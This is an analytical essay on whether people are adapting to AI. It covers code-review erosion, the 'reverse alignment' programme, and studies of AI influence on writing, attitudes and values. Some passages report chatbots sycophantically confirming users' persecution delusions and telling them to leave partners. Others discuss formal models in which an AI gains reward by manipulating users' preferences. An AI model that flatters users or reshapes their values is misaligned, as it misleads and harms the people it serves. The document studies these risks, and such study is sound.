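*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies and studies a third, a mid-sized software company, in detail. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

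The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after that developer started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing over months of use. The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, which is less than the overall rise because it excludes changes that affected everyone. Developers were not assigned to use AI at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

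The median pull request nearly doubled in size, from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. By the company's own measure, people had adapted to AI successfully.

Much of the burden fell on the people who reviewed the code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures suggest that for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 by April 2026, about 99 of which had none.

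The reviewers may have been right to step back. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Even if the company restored full human review, its engineers would still be building on code that no colleague had read.

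A wider survey, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found a similar but weaker pattern in code from 224 organisations. Humans continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight points lower for changes with traceable AI use, but that gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell most for contributors called "fleet operators", presumably a reference to running many AI agents at once. Humans reviewed about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024 and later, across the full set of organisations, fewer than 30%.

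It would be odd to describe the reviewers in the company study as aligned to AI, since nothing about an AI coding tool requires a colleague to approve its work without comment. The pressure came from the volume of code, which the company had made its target. If anyone was aligned to anything, it was the staff to the chief technology officer's goal, with AI as the means. The developers had some choice, since 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never adopted the tools, but the reviewers could hardly refuse the extra work that their colleagues sent them.

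He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. They also cite research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which employers demand more output from AI without giving people time to learn the tools, which undermines the gains they want. Employers cause that failure, so it would be wrong to describe it as a workforce badly aligned with AI.

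### Reverse alignment

Employers can reorganise only their own firms, but a broader programme, which its founders call "reverse alignment", would have whole societies reorganise. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) set it out that summer in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, in the magazine *Noema*, with support from a coalition of 23 people. RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that works on democratic participation, discussed it at a public event in August and promoted it on its blog in September.

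Weyl and colleagues argue that alignment has two sides, and that even a perfectly aligned AI system could do serious harm in a society unprepared for it. They want to redesign institutions, norms and skills "so that societies can harness AI safely and share its benefits widely". Without this work, they expect three failures. AI could raise output without making most people better off, produce more decisions and documents than anyone can check (the company's unread code is a small example), and give governments and large organisations new powers without new limits.

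RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026) argues that billions are going into aligning AI and almost nothing into preparing institutions. It also argues from history that new technologies bring benefits only when organisations change too. Factories benefited from electric motors by reorganising work around them, not just by replacing steam engines.

The programme's twelve "grand challenges" contain quite different kinds of change. Several would make AI and its owners answer to people:

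- AI-generated content would carry a record of its origin.
- Governments would keep permanent records of decisions made with AI, so that legislatures could examine them.
- Developers would pay the people whose work they use as training data, perhaps through bodies like those that collect music royalties.

These proposals direct AI through institutions, as does the law that makes Joan's assistant disclose its bias. Better training and portable qualifications instead help people cope with labour market changes they did not choose. The workplace proposals come closest to aligning humans to AI, because they call for organisations "redesigned around what AI makes possible". Weyl and colleagues say these organisations should have temporary teams and fewer layers of management, but not who would decide on the redesign or whether staff could refuse it.

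Galen Hines-Pierce, another contributor to the programme, goes further and holds that institutions take the shape of the dominant "cognitive technology" of their era (reported in Scully, 2026, *On Reverse Alignment*). Mass production brought large hierarchies, and the internet brought layered standards bodies. Because AI systems now learn from continuous feedback, he thinks institutions should catch up by learning continuously too.

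Even if the history is right, resemblance to a technology is a poor reason to design an institution a certain way. A court that spends a day hearing a tenant's side of an eviction is badly matched to software that can draft a thousand eviction notices in a minute, and that mismatch benefits the tenant. Weyl and colleagues similarly observe that the effort of building a legal case has protected people from frivolous or vengeful uses of state power, and they want new safeguards where AI removes that protection. By their own argument, institutions should sometimes not conform to the technology.

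Their example of India's digital public services shows who may bear the burden when institutions don't. The government gave over 1.3 billion people a biometric identity, which helped hundreds of millions get access to banking. But when the system failed to recognise someone, that person could lose food rations or a pension, and these failures disproportionately affected low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. Many people in these communities shared the scheme's aim, but they had not chosen the scheme, and a family refused its rice could not go to another state for it.

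*Reverse alignment*, a short and mostly sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the programme to building up the field of AI in health care, where the work creates favourable conditions for those who deploy AI. It is reasonable to worry that the programme would do the same, especially given where its founders work. Weyl and White are at Microsoft Research, and Evans also does research at Google. A health service might spend years reorganising its records so that companies can sell it diagnostic tools, and patients would gain only if the tools worked and the terms were good. Weyl and colleagues set the right standard, that the benefits be widely shared. One could apply it to each proposal by asking, before any money is spent, what the patients would get that they could not get without the reorganisation.

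The standard of success for "reverse alignment" is whether people are better off, so it is mostly not about aligning humans to AI. An institution that fitted AI perfectly would fail if only its owners gained. *The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, uses almost the same name for nearly the opposite idea, something to prevent. Its "reverse alignment problem" is that people are already being simplified to suit machines, when measurable stand-ins replace what they care about.

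### Is adapting to a tool harmless?

Many people would find this suspicion excessive. People have always adapted to their tools, and a cook who learns where her oven runs hot loses nothing by it. Adapting is usually what makes a tool worth having. Developers in the company study got little from AI at first and much more after months of practice. If designers waited for systems that required no adjustment, they would withhold much that people want.

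This is right about most skills and some conventions. But the oven stays the same once the cook has learned it, whereas a developer can change an AI system overnight and turn a good habit into a bad one, as the game with Marvin shows. The cook also bought her oven, while Joan's sister did not choose the system that sets her pace and can't replace it.

The opposing argument is that "adaptation" lets a developer shift the work of coping with a badly fitted system onto its users. Suppose a million customers of a retailer each spend two minutes a week rewording requests that its assistant should have understood, for a total of more than 33,000 hours a week. If a team could fix the fault in 2,000 hours, that would be the sensible course, but the retailer pays for the team's time and not the customers'. Each customer loses only two minutes, so few will complain, and most will soon stop noticing.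 The retailer may even cite their growing skill at rewording requests as evidence that people are learning to work with AI.

Neither argument settles every case, because both depend on the drawbacks of the fix and whether the user can refuse. Sometimes no fix exists, or it would make the system worse at something important. Sometimes safety justifies the burden. Shen and colleagues propose realistic training exercises and monitoring dashboards so that people can catch and stop risky behaviour by AI systems. This demands a lot of the people on duty, but somebody has to be able to intervene. However, a company is evading its responsibility if it trains staff to catch a fault that it could afford to remove.

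*Coping means treating AI not as a gadget but as governance*, an expert response published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, contrasts adaptation that expands people's agency with "adaptation that trains people to cope inside systems they no longer understand". The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases people use the system fluently and say they are satisfied. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of agency when they have had to adjust to a lack of alternatives.

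Keeping an alternative available provides better evidence. While the retailer still takes orders by telephone, it can learn something about how well the assistant suits customers from how many of them call. Once it closes the telephone line, every customer who orders from home will use the assistant, including those it suits badly.

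## Does using AI change what people value?

A retailer that closes its telephone line can make customers use its AI assistant without making them like it. Whether their values would eventually change to match their habits is a factual question, separate from whether that change would be good. The philosopher Lenz (2026) thinks people are already adjusting to AI in this general way, and argues in *The Real Alignment Problem (postscript to yesterday’s post)* that the real problem is that "humans tend to align with AI", not how to fit AI to people.

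Whether he is right depends on what about people is supposed to be aligning. People clearly write differently when AI helps them, and a conversation with AI can change their minds about a policy, at least for a while. Schwartz defines values as beliefs about what is desirable that hold across situations. There is little evidence so far that AI changes values in this sense, partly because most of the experiments measured something else.

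### Wording and style

Lenz points to a growing similarity in the tone of people's writing and in how they structure arguments. He compares this to how people conceal their dialects and accents, and to how presentations changed after PowerPoint arrived.

An experiment supports his point about sameness. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed and which they could accept with the tab key.

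The researchers then scored how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. The average score rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on unaided texts and 83.5% on assisted ones. The Indian writers also moved further towards the Americans' natural style than the Americans moved towards theirs. Unaided essays about Diwali tended to include details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

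The test overstated the statistical certainty of the similarity result because it treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when 118 people had written all of them. More importantly, the result shows only that the texts became more alike. On average, the AI supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'. Two people who each have the same program write half their essay will produce similar essays even if neither of them has changed. To find out whether the writers had changed, the researchers would have had to remove the suggestions and check whether the new style persisted.

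The leave request task is the most likely to mislead. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to bring out the writers' underlying cultural values, and the program's accuracy fell furthest on it, from 82.9% to 60% (guessing would be right about half the time). This drop doesn't necessarily mean that AI changed the writers' values, because GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the task included the stock phrases "finds you well" and "request a two-week". An Indian employee could accept these without changing her view of what she owes her boss.

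Readers may still infer people's views from text that AI helped write. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how writing with AI systematically changes how readers see writers and their opinions. If Joan has an AI polish her complaint about the salmon, the shop manager may take her for a calmer or more formal person than she is. Someone who reads a million similar texts and concludes that people now think alike would be making the same mistake.

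The comparison with accents suggests the same caution. A woman who hides her Glasgow accent at a job interview is adjusting to what she imagines the panel expects, which is the process Lenz describes. She may love the accent and resent having to hide it. She changes her speech because she wants the job, and her values can stay the same.

### Beliefs and judgements

AI can also affect judgements that people make themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased, across several kinds of judgement and several algorithms, including a widely used image generator. It suggests that one reason AI might influence people differently than other people do is that AI judgements tend to be less noisy. For example, if some of Joan's friends overestimate the cost of a week's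 food and others underestimate it, she won't learn any particular error from them, but she would learn to guess high from an assistant whose estimates are always 10% too high.

An AI's flattery can affect what people value even if the AI has no bias of its own. Training models on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of sycophancy in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

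About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common mechanism was the AI sycophantically validating what the user said, and outright fabrication was rare. In the worst cases, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and the AI emphatically confirmed it, treating technical glitches as proof. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and most still believed it.

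These figures are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs by talking to a friend or reading a forum.

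Sycophancy is an awkward case for Lenz's claim because the AI takes its view from the user. If a man suspects his neighbour of spying and becomes certain of it after talking to the AI, the AI has strengthened his own opinion rather than given him a new one.

### Attitudes on a single issue

Much of this research began with an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. The assistant used GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's.

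Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this effect came from text borrowed from the assistant, as in the cross-cultural experiment. But Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed participants after the task on whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written unaided, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, compared with a shift of about 0.5 in the posts. People's writing therefore moved more than twice as far as their views, so judging their views by their writing would have greatly overestimated the change.

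Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant argued against their own opinion, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced. The assistant also influenced participants from their first sentence. The researchers would have expected a more gradual change if it had been persuading them with arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers who get inline suggestions evaluate and elaborate on them instead of searching their memories for ideas. Asked about self-service tills, Joan might have thought of her sister's job. But if the first suggestion is about shorter queues, she may write a sensible paragraph about queues and never get to her sister's job.

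Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes once, shortly after the writing task, so their experiment can't show whether the change lasted. They didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. This matters for any study of values, because people whose views have changed may misremember what they used to think.

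*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested open persuasion and followed people for months. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

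Relative to that group, the AI systems moved people by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

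The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

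Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that people had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the lasting effect was small, and it was measured on one question after a conversation in which the AI was being as persuasive as it could.

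### Preferences

People can also change how they rank particular options. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

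Participants gave away more of the pound than they otherwise would have, but their values may not have changed. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so a participant who already cared about children might have learned that a small gift does more than she thought. The null result months later fits this explanation as well as any other, because she could have forgotten the figures and still cared as much as before.

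The writing experiment also offers a hint about preferences. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. That could easily be chance, since three sushi lovers placed at random among the 60 Indian participants would all land in the AI group about one time in five. Agarwal and colleagues call for further research. Even a real difference would not show that anyone's taste had changed, because accepting "sushi" may just have been quicker than typing "chicken biryani".

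### Values

Very few of these researchers measured values. Agarwal and colleagues had every participant fill in a short version of Schwartz's values survey after the writing tasks, but used it only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of its ten values. Because participants were randomly assigned to write with or without AI, the survey could also be used to compare the values of those two groups. The test would be weak, however. With 24 Indians in one group and 36 in the other, it would probably miss any difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and few people would expect four short writing tasks to have that large an effect.

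*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered trial designed to measure values. In each of three phases, 200 adults read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote a response to that person, and completed a values questionnaire. In the second phase, some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed reply that the researchers had compiled from the three systems' output. In the trial, talking to the AI shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. In Schwartz's theory, these values, such as achievement and pleasure, concern a person's own outcomes, whereas values such as benevolence concern other people. According to the paper's title, the shift was temporary.

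This well-designed study provides the most direct evidence that AI can affect how people rank their values. The researchers randomly chose who talked to the AI and measured everyone's values before, during and after. They also compared each person's advice with two conversations the same model had about the same dilemma, one with that person and one without them. If the advice more closely resembled the person's own conversation, that conversation probably influenced it.

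There are three reasons for caution about what the trial shows:

- The comparison group also read AI text. If that text shifted their values as well, the trial would understate the total effect of AI.
- Nobody discussed the dilemma with another person. Ten minutes of talking through somebody's troubles with a friend might also make personal concerns seem more important, and then the shift would be due to conversation rather than AI.
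- A value that someone ranks higher for a short time may just be on her mind. Joan would probably rate health as more important in a hospital waiting room, and nobody would say that the waiting room had changed her values.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, that the changes last. How much this bears on values in Schwartz's sense depends on what the study measured. Psychologists often study people's moral views by asking how wrong a particular act is. In the terms used here, the answer is an attitude, because it has a specific object. A person can come to judge white lies less harshly without changing how she ranks honesty among her values. A lasting change in attitudes would be in line with the persuasion results, but a lasting change in how people rank their values would go well beyond anything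 else described here and would need replication before anyone relied on it heavily.

Sharma and colleagues searched ordinary Claude conversations for "value judgment distortion", in which someone makes judgements that are not true to her own values. They use "value" in Schwartz's sense. They found potential for this distortion where users asked the AI to settle moral questions, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. The AI labelled the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, and users seldom pushed back. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions (of beliefs, value judgements or actions) was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

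They found no actual case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred. They could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, so the method would miss a thorough change of values. Suppose a woman has always put loyalty first, and after months of asking an AI about her marriage she comes to put independence first. If she now sincerely agrees with its advice, she will have no regret to express. The method is more likely to catch people whose values have *not* changed. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and then told it things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They could feel this way only because they still judged the messages by their own standards.

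A person who lets an AI make her moral judgements loses something important, whether or not a survey would detect it. Sharma and colleagues call such conversations potentially disempowering for this reason. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so developers who train on such ratings might make the problem worse. But losing judgement is still different from a change in values, because she could recover by using her own values again, which she couldn't do if the values themselves had changed.

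### Why a changed attitude is not yet a changed value

Shen and colleagues' claim that using AI changes people's values seems to rest on a tempting inference from effects like these, that if 14 minutes with an AI can change someone's view of a policy, years with one must change what she cares about.

The difficulty is that attitudes depend on facts as well as values. A simple model shows how. Suppose Joan's attitude to a ban on eggs from caged hens is the sum of what she thinks it would do for each thing she cares about, multiplied by how much she cares about it. She gives animals a weight of 3 and low prices a weight of 2. She thinks the ban would help animals a little (+1) and raise prices a lot (−2):

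3 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −1

So she opposes it. An AI then gives her figures suggesting that prices would rise only a little (−1):

3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = +1

She now supports the ban, but her values haven't changed. She would also have reached +1 if her beliefs about prices had stayed the same and her concern for animals had risen from 3 to 5. A researcher who asked only about the ban would record the same change of mind in both cases.

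The persuasion experiments favour the first explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, as one would expect if the AI mainly changed people's beliefs about a policy. They note that their data also fit other explanations, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. None of the explanations they mention requires participants to care about anything new.

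The writing experiment is harder to explain this way, because the assistant influenced people who didn't notice and who seem not to have been weighing arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so that after writing in favour of social media, they conclude that they approve of it. A similar process could in principle affect values. A manager who lets an AI write staff appraisals that all praise ambition might, after some years, conclude that she admires ambition. This is a hypothesis, though, and the experiment tested one opinion on a subject the researchers chose because few people have entrenched views on it.

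Values are probably harder to change than opinions of that kind. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), on gender bias in writing with predictive text, cites research showing that examples that contradict a stereotype can briefly weaken implicit biases but seldom change them much, whereas people revise weaker attitudes when they see new data. This is only an analogy, since values are not implicit biases, but it suggests that a shift in a weakly held opinion is a poor guide to what would happen to a deeply held commitment.

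The strongest reason to take value change seriously anyway is that many people now talk to AI every day, while the experiments involved only one conversation or a few. But we can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying the results. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, one a week would move Joan almost 99 points in a year on a 100-point scale, which is absurd. The effect must level off at some point, but the experiments don't show where.

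So there is little evidence at present that AI's influence on attitudes extends to values. The attitude experiments show that AI can influence people, sometimes without their noticing, but not that it changes what they care about. The one trial described here that directly measured how people rank values found a change that faded.

### What would show that values had changed

A convincing study would measure values directly, before people start using the AI, because they may not remember accurately what they used to care about. *AI and My Values* (2026), which tested how well a chatbot could infer people's values from casual conversation, used a suitable instrument, Schwartz's revised questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. Each value's score is the average of its three answers minus the person's average across all 57 items.

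The subtraction matters because some people rate everything highly. Suppose Joan's overall average is 4, and she scores 5 on concern for nature and 3 on achievement. Her corrected scores are +1 and −1. If she is in a better mood next time and rates everything one point higher, her corrected scores stay the same, since they change only when her priorities do. But the corrected scores always add up to zero, so when one rises, others must fall. A researcher who sees achievement rise relative to nature can't tell from these scores alone whether Joan cares more about achievement or less about nature.

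The study would also have to run for months, assign people to AI systems at random, and measure their values again some time after they stopped using them. Few people would agree to give up AI for a year, so researchers might instead give everyone an assistant and vary which values its advice tends to favor. One assistant might stress personal success, and the other obligations to family. If the two groups' values diverged, the assistants would be the likely cause. Such a study would deliberately try to change people's values, so participants would have to know this and consent.

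Such a trial would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the attitude shift from co-writing, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two groups. If the effect on values shrank to a seventh over the following months, as the effect on policy attitudes did, they would need 49 times as many, or about 19,000 per group. If they also measure values beforehand, and people's earlier and later scores correlate at 0.8, the requirement falls to about 7,000 per group. A trial with 200 people can detect a large, immediate shift, but if it finds no shift later, a small one could still remain.

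To separate values from beliefs and attitudes, researchers should ask people about several issues that involve the same value. Suppose an assistant spends six months defending caged eggs to people who care about animals. The table shows how to interpret the possible results.

| What changes in the participants | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Their view of caged eggs, and their beliefs about how hens live | They learned something about hens, or the assistant misled them |
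| Their view of caged eggs only | Their attitude changed on one issue |
| Their views of eggs, fur and fishing, but only while they use the assistant | It drew their attention to other considerations |
| Their views of all three and their ranking of values, months after they stop using it | Their values changed |

Even the last row relies on what people say, so it would help to observe what they do when it costs them money. If people who used to pay an extra pound for free-range eggs stop doing so when shopping without an AI assistant, and the price hasn't changed, their survey answers become more credible.

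No trial of this kind would settle Lenz's claim. He is interested mainly in how reading and writing produce knowledge, especially in the humanities, where people adapt to what they imagine their readers expect. A historian who never uses AI still reads colleagues who do, competes with them for journal space, and may start to write like them. A trial would put her in the comparison group even though AI had influenced her, so the two groups could look the same even if both had changed. Researchers would have to compare whole communities, such as academic fields or countries, that took up AI at different times, and they would need measurements of values from before it arrived. Some exist for Schwartz's values, because his surveys began long before chatbots.

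## Can a two-way definition of alignment be satisfied by changing people's values?

If "aligned" means that a person's values match an AI system's objectives, and either may change to produce the match, then changing the person's values to fit the AI would count as success. The definition has this loophole even though there is little evidence so far that AI changes what people value.

### Two ways to close a gap

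The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system is aligned with a person to the extent that its objectives are close to her values.
2. Distance has no direction. Leeds is as far from London as London is from Leeds.
3. On a two-way view, the person may move as well as the AI.
4. So moving the person towards the AI improves alignment exactly as much as moving the AI the same distance towards her.

Suppose Joan cares about only two things when she shops: using her own judgement, which she weights at 0.8, and speed, which she weights at 0.2. Her assistant's objective weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. Each Friday the assistant can show her a shortlist and let her choose (option X), which scores 10 for own judgement and 2 for speed, or it can fill the basket and pay (option Y), which scores 3 and 9.

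By the assistant's weights, Y wins:

X: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4
Y: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2

By Joan's weights, X wins easily:

X: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
Y: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2

The assistant picks Y, so Joan gets half of what she could have had. If her weights drift to 0.3 and 0.7 after a year of Fridays, the assistant still picks Y, but Y is now worth 7.2 to her. A customer survey would show her satisfaction rising from 4.2 to 7.2, and the gap between her weights and the assistant's would be zero, although nobody had improved the assistant.

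The table compares this with other ways of closing the gap, which it measures as the difference in the weight given to own judgement.

| Who moves | Joan's final weight on own judgement | Assistant's final weight | Gap | Assistant picks | Worth by Joan's final weights | Worth by her original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Y | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | X | 8.4 | 8.4 |
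| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | X | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Y | 7.2 | 4.2 |

If alignment is defined only by the size of the gap, the last three rows are equally good. Meeting halfway is not a safe rule either, because with these scores the assistant picks X only if the shared weight on own judgement is above 0.5. A compromise at 0.55 gives Joan what she originally wanted, but one at 0.45 does not.

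Joan's satisfaction is not a reliable way to distinguish the rows. She ends up happier when the assistant moves (8.4) than when she does (7.2), but that depends on the scores. If X had scored 8 for own judgement instead of 10, it would be worth only 6.8 to the original Joan. Changing her would then leave her more satisfied than serving her well, so a system built to maximise satisfaction would have a reason to change her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

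The same problem arises with groups. Suppose the retailer runs one assistant for both Joan and a neighbour who gives their own judgement a weight of 0.2. The assistant is set at 0.5, which is 0.3 away from each of them. If both drift to 0.5, the assistant matches them and the retailer doesn't need a second version. According to *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate people.

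### When an AI's actions change the person it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward, aiming to collect as much reward as possible. In alignment work, the reward function represents what people want and is normally fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences drift constantly with experience, while a reward model at best compresses them into a single function.

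Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, to the model. θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, so the same action can have different rewards under different states of mind. The AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

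In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently never wants to see them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them, even if he later stops being one. No behaviour of the AI is best by both his original and his changed preferences, so defining what an aligned AI would do requires first deciding which preferences count.

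Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to answer that question.

| Definition of alignment | Which state of mind judges the AI | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's state at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's state at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's state at the start | It entrenches early views, and can still push people away from them |
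| Natural-shifts reward | The states the person would have gone through without the AI | It gives up on doing better than that, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's state at each moment, but the AI may not alter how that state develops | It often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's present state, with the AI looking one step ahead | Some bad influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
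| Privileged reward | One state that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still lead the AI to push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | It often leaves the AI nothing to do |

Real-time reward scores an AI by how satisfied people are as they go along, so it can favor changing their values. Suppose the first conspiracy theory the AI shows Bob turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates that one −100 and each later one +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, the AI breaks even after two rounds and is ahead from the third. Final reward is worse because a single exposure is enough. Bob judges that exposure after he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he approves of it.

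Joan's case works the same way, but more slowly. Take the version in which X is worth 6.8 to her, and suppose, unrealistically, that one week of Y is enough to change her weights. After seven weeks, the AI has earned 47.6 points if it served her as she was and 47.4 if it changed her. After eight weeks, the totals are 54.4 and 54.6, so changing her is ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible switch between them. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than the best the unchanged person could get, real-time reward favours influence whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

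An AI that plans only one step ahead does not account for the later benefits of influencing people, but it can still influence them when the benefit is immediate and the harm comes later. Clickbait, the paper's example, increases engagement immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations. Only an AI with a longer planning horizon would take that distrust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

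Judging by the person's original state of mind seems safer, because the AI gains nothing by making the person easier to please. This works well for the original Bob, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will keep him one and draw him back if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because he may keep saying he wants more of the same.

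This definition also doesn't stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves this ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable. The definitions based on natural shifts and on a privileged state can fail in the same way if outcomes are judged by what Derek wants when he has the ambition.

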